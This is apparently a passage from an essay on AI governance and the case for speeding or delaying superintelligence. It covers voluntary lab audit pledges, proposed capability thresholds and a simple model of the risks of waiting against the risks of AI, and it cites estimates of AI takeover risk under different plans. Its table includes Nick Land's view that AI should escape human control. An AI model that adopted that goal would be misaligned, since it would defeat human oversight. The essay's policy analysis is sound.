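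The Accord had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

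This is evidence against the claim that governments are too slow to act on AI. Officials got six competitors to sign a common document and, about nine weeks later, to accept deadlines. But the companies have so far agreed only to things they were willing to do. The real test will come when an auditor finds a fault that a company would rather not fix. At present, nobody could fine the company or stop it from releasing the system. Each company also hires its own auditor, as Enron did. The Accord refers vaguely to future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving it legal force. However, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating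 them.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

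They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in four on average has a perplexity of about 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but two models with the same score may differ greatly in what they can do if one has had much more practice at, say, breaking into computers.

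Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. To explain why they wanted shared rules, they said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that without common standards cautious laboratories would be left behind. They were describing the kind of trap that Scott Alexander called Moloch. Their reasoning supports stronger institutions, although Brockman had earlier helped to fund a campaign against state AI laws.

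An advocate of the race would object that limits on American companies will not bind Chinese ones. Altman seems to have recognized this, since he asked the United Nations Security Council in September for shared international standards. Any such agreement would have to include China, and someone would have to verify it.

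## What the cases share, and whether weak institutions are a reason for speed

Almost every advocate of speed has distrusted some institutions and relied on others. Max More distrusted regulators but relied on markets, Yudkowsky distrusted boards and voters but relied on engineers, and Aschenbrenner distrusted treaties but relied on the United States. Nick Land was an exception who relied on nobody, and he did not expect people to benefit.

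| Case | Whom it distrusts, and why | What AI is supposed to do | Who benefits | AI's own danger | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962–65 | Committees, which communicate slowly; rival states, which can't agree | Give advice, and perhaps merge into a world government | Humanity | Real, but a docile machine could explain how to control it | The United Nations |
| Extropians, 1988–2004 | Regulators and planners, who know too little to direct progress | Serve as one tool among many | Individuals who choose to use it | Serious in More's view, but distant | Individuals and markets |
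| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000 | States, which would fight a nanowar; boards and voters, who would meddle | Prevent the nanowar | Everyone, if it goes well | A 40 to 90 per cent chance of a bad result, which he accepted | The engineers who build it |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Treaties and bans, which a single cheat could ruin | Speed up defences and advise on policy | Present and future people | Unavoidable at some point, so better faced first | Left open, within an international framework |
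| Goertzel, 2011 | Regulators, who are slow; rival states, which would exploit restraint | Police dangerous technology for up to 200 years | Everyone in its care | Smaller if the AI can't rapidly improve itself | Preferably an open international project |
| Land, from 1994 | Democracy and government, which hold capitalism back | Escape human control | Capitalism and its machines | No objection | Nobody |
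| Effective accelerationism, from 2022 | Regulators and central authorities, which are ignorant and dangerous | Create abundance and spread intelligence | People, or whatever replaces them | Mostly dismissed | Competing firms and communities |
| National race, from 2024 | Rival states, treaties and some domestic regulators | Give one country a decisive lead | That country first, then others | Serious for Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead partly to gain time for safety | One government and its companies |

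Yudkowsky wanted speed because he thought a catastrophe was near. His argument depended on when it would come, so evidence could count against it. If nanotechnology had looked a century away, he would have had little reason to hurry. He accepted a large risk from AI because he thought waiting was worse.

Effective accelerationists mostly see restraint itself as the danger. Their reason for hurrying doesn't depend on a deadline, and no treaty or discovery would remove it, because they think central control and lost cures do harm at any time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Semafor, accelerationists dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But people can support a delay even if they think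 destruction is unlikely, just as they insure houses that will probably never burn down.

Supporters of a national race trust one state, so which country they think should hurry depends on which state they trust. Yudkowsky's argument was the same in every country, but a Chinese strategist who accepted Aschenbrenner's reasoning about leads and treaties would conclude that China should hurry. If the United States and China both act on that reasoning, each gives the other a stronger reason to race.

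### When delay helps

All of these cases except Land's depend on some comparison between the risks of waiting and the risks of AI. A small model makes the comparison explicit. Let *r* be the yearly risk of another catastrophe that a successful AI would end, and let *p*(*T*) be the chance that an AI built after *T* years turns out well. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the AI, so the chance of a good outcome is:

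*p*(*T*) × e^(−*rT*)

The second factor is the chance of getting through *T* years without the other catastrophe. If *r* is 1 per cent, this chance is 99 per cent for one year and 90.5 per cent for ten.

Delay helps only while the yearly percentage growth in *p* exceeds *r*, the risk of catastrophe during that year. If a year of work raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.51, a 2 per cent increase, the delay is worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk but not at 3 per cent. Bostrom notes that Binder's 2021 model leads to the same rule.

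Suppose that *r* is 1 per cent and that an AI built today has an even chance of turning out well. A ten-year delay is then worthwhile if it raises *p* from 0.50 to above 0.55, or by just over half a percentage point a year, because 0.55 × 0.905 is about 0.50.

Yudkowsky's figures from 1999 set a much higher bar for delay. In March he gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of survival and expected nanowar before 2015. If the whole 70 per cent chance of ruin came from nanowar, spread evenly over 16 years, then e^(−16*r*) is 0.30 and *r* is about 7.5 per cent. Humanity would then have only a 47 per cent chance of surviving a ten-year delay. If an AI built at once had a 0.30 chance of turning out well, within the 10 to 60 per cent range he gave that October, the delay would have to raise *p* to about 0.64 to be worthwhile. If *p* had started above 0.47, even a ten-year delay that made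 AI perfectly safe would not have been worth the risk.

His conclusion therefore follows from his numbers, at least if hurrying didn't make the AI more dangerous. The calculation slightly overstates his case, because some of his 70 per cent presumably came from hostile AI and shouldn't be counted in *r*.

### Estimates of what a year costs and what it buys

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated both sides of the comparison. For the risk of waiting, he used figures from *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war and the same for climate change. McAleese added up the dangers that already exist, including asteroids and natural pandemics, and got a total of about 0.003 per cent a year.

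He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year of delay prevents about 300 times as much risk as it adds. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, people could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

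The risks from other future technologies are a better reason to hurry. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other new dangers add up to about 8 per cent this century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. McAleese thought humanity might not be competent to develop such technologies safely without an AI's help. McAleese also thought accelerating AI might make people safer if the combined risk from these technologies exceeded the risk from AI, or was rising.

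But comparing 8 per cent with 10 per cent doesn't settle whether to wait another year, because most of the 8 per cent would fall in other years. Spread over a century, it comes to less than 0.1 per cent a year. McAleese's one-point improvement raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.51, or by 2 per cent, which is more than twenty times as much. Even if alignment research were only a tenth as productive as he guessed, the gain from a year of it would still exceed the loss from waiting.

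His assumption of steady progress also makes the best decision surprisingly extreme. A gain of one percentage point a year is a 2 per cent increase when *p* is 0.50, and shrinks to 1 per cent as *p* approaches 1. If *r* is above 2 per cent, people should build at once, and if it is below 1 per cent, they should wait the full fifty years until alignment is solved. A moderate delay is best only if *r* is between these rates. If early research solves the easiest problems and later research achieves less, moderate delays are best for a wider range of *r*.

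In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies a shorter delay that would achieve far more. Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, figures Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Gan supposes that a regulator caps the monthly risk at about 1 per cent and allows at most 12 months of delay.

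In one plan that meets both conditions, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI along the path it would otherwise have taken. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a year's delay lets it repeat the original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety and customers. Putting all the spare computing power into safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. If the delay lasts a year, *p* rises from 0.25 to 0.92, and waiting would be a mistake only if a different catastrophe had more than a 73 per cent chance of striking during that year.

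The result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured this. In the example, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. With every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all of them take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline.

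These inputs are judgements, and precise arithmetic doesn't make them more reliable. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 per cent but calls such estimates "a wild guess". The model is most useful for finding out which inputs would change the decision if they were different.

### Three effects of weak institutions

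Weak institutions raise *r*, lower *p* and may waste the delay. These effects don't all favour speed, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that *r* is 1 per cent and that ten years of preparation would raise *p* from 0.50 to 0.65. Waiting then gives a 59 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 50 per cent for building now, so waiting is better. If governments are so bad at containing other dangers that *r* is 3 per cent, waiting gives only a 48 per cent chance, and building now is better.

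But weak institutions also affect the AI. Suppose that commercial pressure and poor oversight lower *p* to 0.30 today, and that ten years of work would still add 15 points. Waiting would then give 33 per cent, so it is better than building now. The 15 points matter more when *p* is low, because they raise it by half instead of by less than a third. If governments and companies waste two thirds of the delay, however, *p* rises only to 0.35. Waiting then gives 26 per cent, so building now is better.

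Each change made the institutions worse, and each reversed the decision. A person who knows only that institutions are inadequate therefore can't tell whether to hurry, because the answer depends on what the institutions are bad at and how bad they are.

The deadline argument is based on the effect on *r*. In October 1999 Yudkowsky added that nanotechnology and AI would keep getting easier "until eventually one person can do it", which would make *r* rise over time. If so, a long delay would be much more dangerous than a short one. But people can also lower *r* directly, and even a modest repair to institutions can make waiting much safer. If arms control had halved Yudkowsky's 7.5 per cent, a ten-year delay would have needed to raise *p* from 0.30 to only about 0.44, instead of 0.64.

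### The same institutions build the AI

The best argument against haste concerns the effect on *p*. Anyone who thinks governments can't contain engineered viruses has to explain why companies that those governments oversee, or fail to oversee, would handle superintelligence well. The arms races, elections and stock markets that advocates of haste cite as reasons we need AI would also shape how it is developed.

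Shulman and Armstrong, who wrote about AI arms races for the anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*, argued that the country that builds advanced AI first gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of an accident. Each country therefore has a reason to take more risk than is good for the world. They thought that careful, centralised work with plenty of time would very probably avoid disaster, but that an arms race might not allow it. They also expected the most optimistic or careless countries to take the lead.

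Competition can favour the most optimistic developer even if nobody is careless. Suppose five laboratories could each launch the same system, and they estimate the chance of disaster at 5, 12, 20, 30 and 38 per cent. If each is willing to launch at anything below 10 per cent, only the laboratory with the 5 per cent estimate goes ahead. If the average estimate of 21 per cent is closest to the truth, the world takes about twice the risk that any of the laboratories thought acceptable.

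In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover in five situations that differ in effort and political will. The estimates range from 7 per cent in the best situation to 75 per cent in the worst, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent a takeover. If takeover were the only way for AI to turn out badly, *p* would range from 0.25 to 0.93. With *r* at 1 per cent, it would be worth waiting up to about 130 years to get from the worst situation to the best. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that the quality of the institutions building AI could matter far more than a few years of exposure to other dangers.

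Some people who work on AI also doubt that they will get enough time. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says that a deep understanding of AI systems could take many years, and that developers can't count on waiting that long before they use early AGI because the industry is competitive and lacks regulation. The post still describes a good outcome as likely.

An accelerationist can answer that companies are more competent than governments, so a low opinion of regulators doesn't imply a low *p*. That is plausible for ordinary engineering, where a firm that sells faulty products loses customers. But Shulman and Armstrong's argument applies to competent companies too. A company could be excellent at building AI and still take too much risk, because other people would bear most of the harm.

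### Whether people would waste the delay

The accelerationists' best argument is that people would waste the time gained by delay. If delay adds nothing to *p*, the chance of a good outcome falls with each year of waiting, and by the formula it is best to build immediately even if *p* is only 0.05. Critics who complain that institutions are building AI badly can't just assume that the same institutions would use ten more years well.

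Bostrom's warnings about secret projects and useless paperwork support this argument, and he lists subtler ways to waste a pause. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A campaign for a pause could also lead AI companies to unite and marginalise their critics. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. McAleese adds that cheaper computers would let more groups build a superintelligence, including some too poor to employ a safety team.

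Yet Gan's plan works because computers improve during the delay. A laboratory that has promised to repeat its old development path can use the extra computing power for safety, but laboratories in an open race will use it to go faster. The same tenfold increase in computing power could therefore make the end of a pause safer or more dangerous, depending on whether someone can enforce the promise.

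The AI Futures Project's plan tries to deal with this problem. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the project's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan but is not listed as a co-author, explains that the two countries would send all new AI chips to data centres that both could inspect. They would raise the permitted level of AI together, then pause at about the level of top human experts so that AIs at that level could work on alignment.

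Alexander still wants them to hurry, because he expects the agreement to break down eventually. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The plan's designers also assume that each country might hide 1.5 per cent of its chips. They calculate that these hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Alexander thinks the delay should last decades rather than centuries.

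Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how likely such an agreement is to hold. Suppose *r* is 1 per cent and an AI built today has a 0.50 chance of turning out well. Suppose also that after ten years this chance, *p*, would be 0.85 if the agreement held, but 0.45 if countries had cheated and raced in secret. The delay is then worthwhile if the agreement has more than about a 26 per cent chance of holding. An agreement with a one in ten chance of collapsing each year would last the decade 35 per cent of the time, which is enough. If the yearly chance were one in five, it would last only 11 per cent of the time, and building now would be better.

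People who favour a delay disagree about how to use it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, because someone might discover an algorithm that could run a superintelligence on modest computers. Kokotajlo objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and check developers' safety claims. Both dangers are real, and a policy that reduces one tends to increase the other.

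The argument from waste is strong only if people would waste nearly all of the extra time. With *r* at 1 per cent, a ten-year delay breaks even if it raises *p* from 0.50 to about 0.55. And if companies and governments would learn nothing useful about safety in ten years, it is hard to believe that they are about to build a safe superintelligence now. An accelerationist who relies on this argument is probably recommending a bad gamble on the ground that waiting would not improve the odds.

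### What the model leaves out

AI can increase the other risks. Existing systems may help people make weapons, and a race to build better ones may make war more likely. Suppose *r* is 3 per cent but AI development causes two thirds of it. A pause that removed that part would bring *r* back to 1 per cent and make waiting the better choice in the first example, where preparation raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.65. But if the danger comes from AI systems already in use, a pause on new ones would prolong it. In Bostrom's terms, Gan treats running an AI as a state risk and creating a more capable one as a step risk.

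The model also assumes that if AI turns out well, every other danger ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against this all-or-nothing view. Even if developers solve alignment, a small group could use superintelligence to take power, and countries would still have to agree on what rights digital minds should have and who may claim resources in space.

The model also leaves out rivals, who are central to the case for a national race. Suppose an American AI would have a 70 per cent chance of turning out well and a Chinese one 40 per cent, and China has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 67 per cent. If America pauses alone, the chance that its AI turns out well might rise to 80 per cent, but if China's chance of finishing first rises to 40 per cent, the overall chance falls to 64 per cent. If both countries pause and China's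 chance of finishing first stays at 10 per cent, the overall chance rises to at least 76 per cent. A supporter of the race can therefore be right to oppose a unilateral pause and still have good reason to want a joint one.

The formula assigns no value to the time before AI arrives. With *r* at 0.1 per cent, humanity would last a thousand years on average without superintelligence. If nothing could raise *p* above 0.05, giving up those centuries for a 1 in 20 chance of something better would still score higher under the formula. Someone who highly values a thousand years of ordinary human life will disagree with that ranking, even if they accept every probability.

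People also don't have to choose a date in advance. In one version of Bostrom's 2026 model, developers test the AI each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail the test. The best plan is to launch sooner after a series of passes and later after a series of failures. Bostrom points out that this helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, so weak institutions could also make good evidence useless.

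Finally, people who agree on all the probabilities may still want different launch dates. Bostrom observes that old and sick people, if they consider only their own interests, have more reason to want an early launch because they may not live to see a later one. Suppose again that ten years would raise *p* from 0.50 to 0.65. A woman with a 10 per cent risk of dying each year has about a 24 per cent chance of living through the delay and a successful launch, so she would do better with the 50 per cent chance from an AI built today. Her granddaughter, whose yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, has a 64 per cent chance with the delay. Estimates of *r* and *p* cannot settle whose interests should count for more. Haggstrom would leave the decision to a solid majority of the world's people, but no existing institution could hold that vote.
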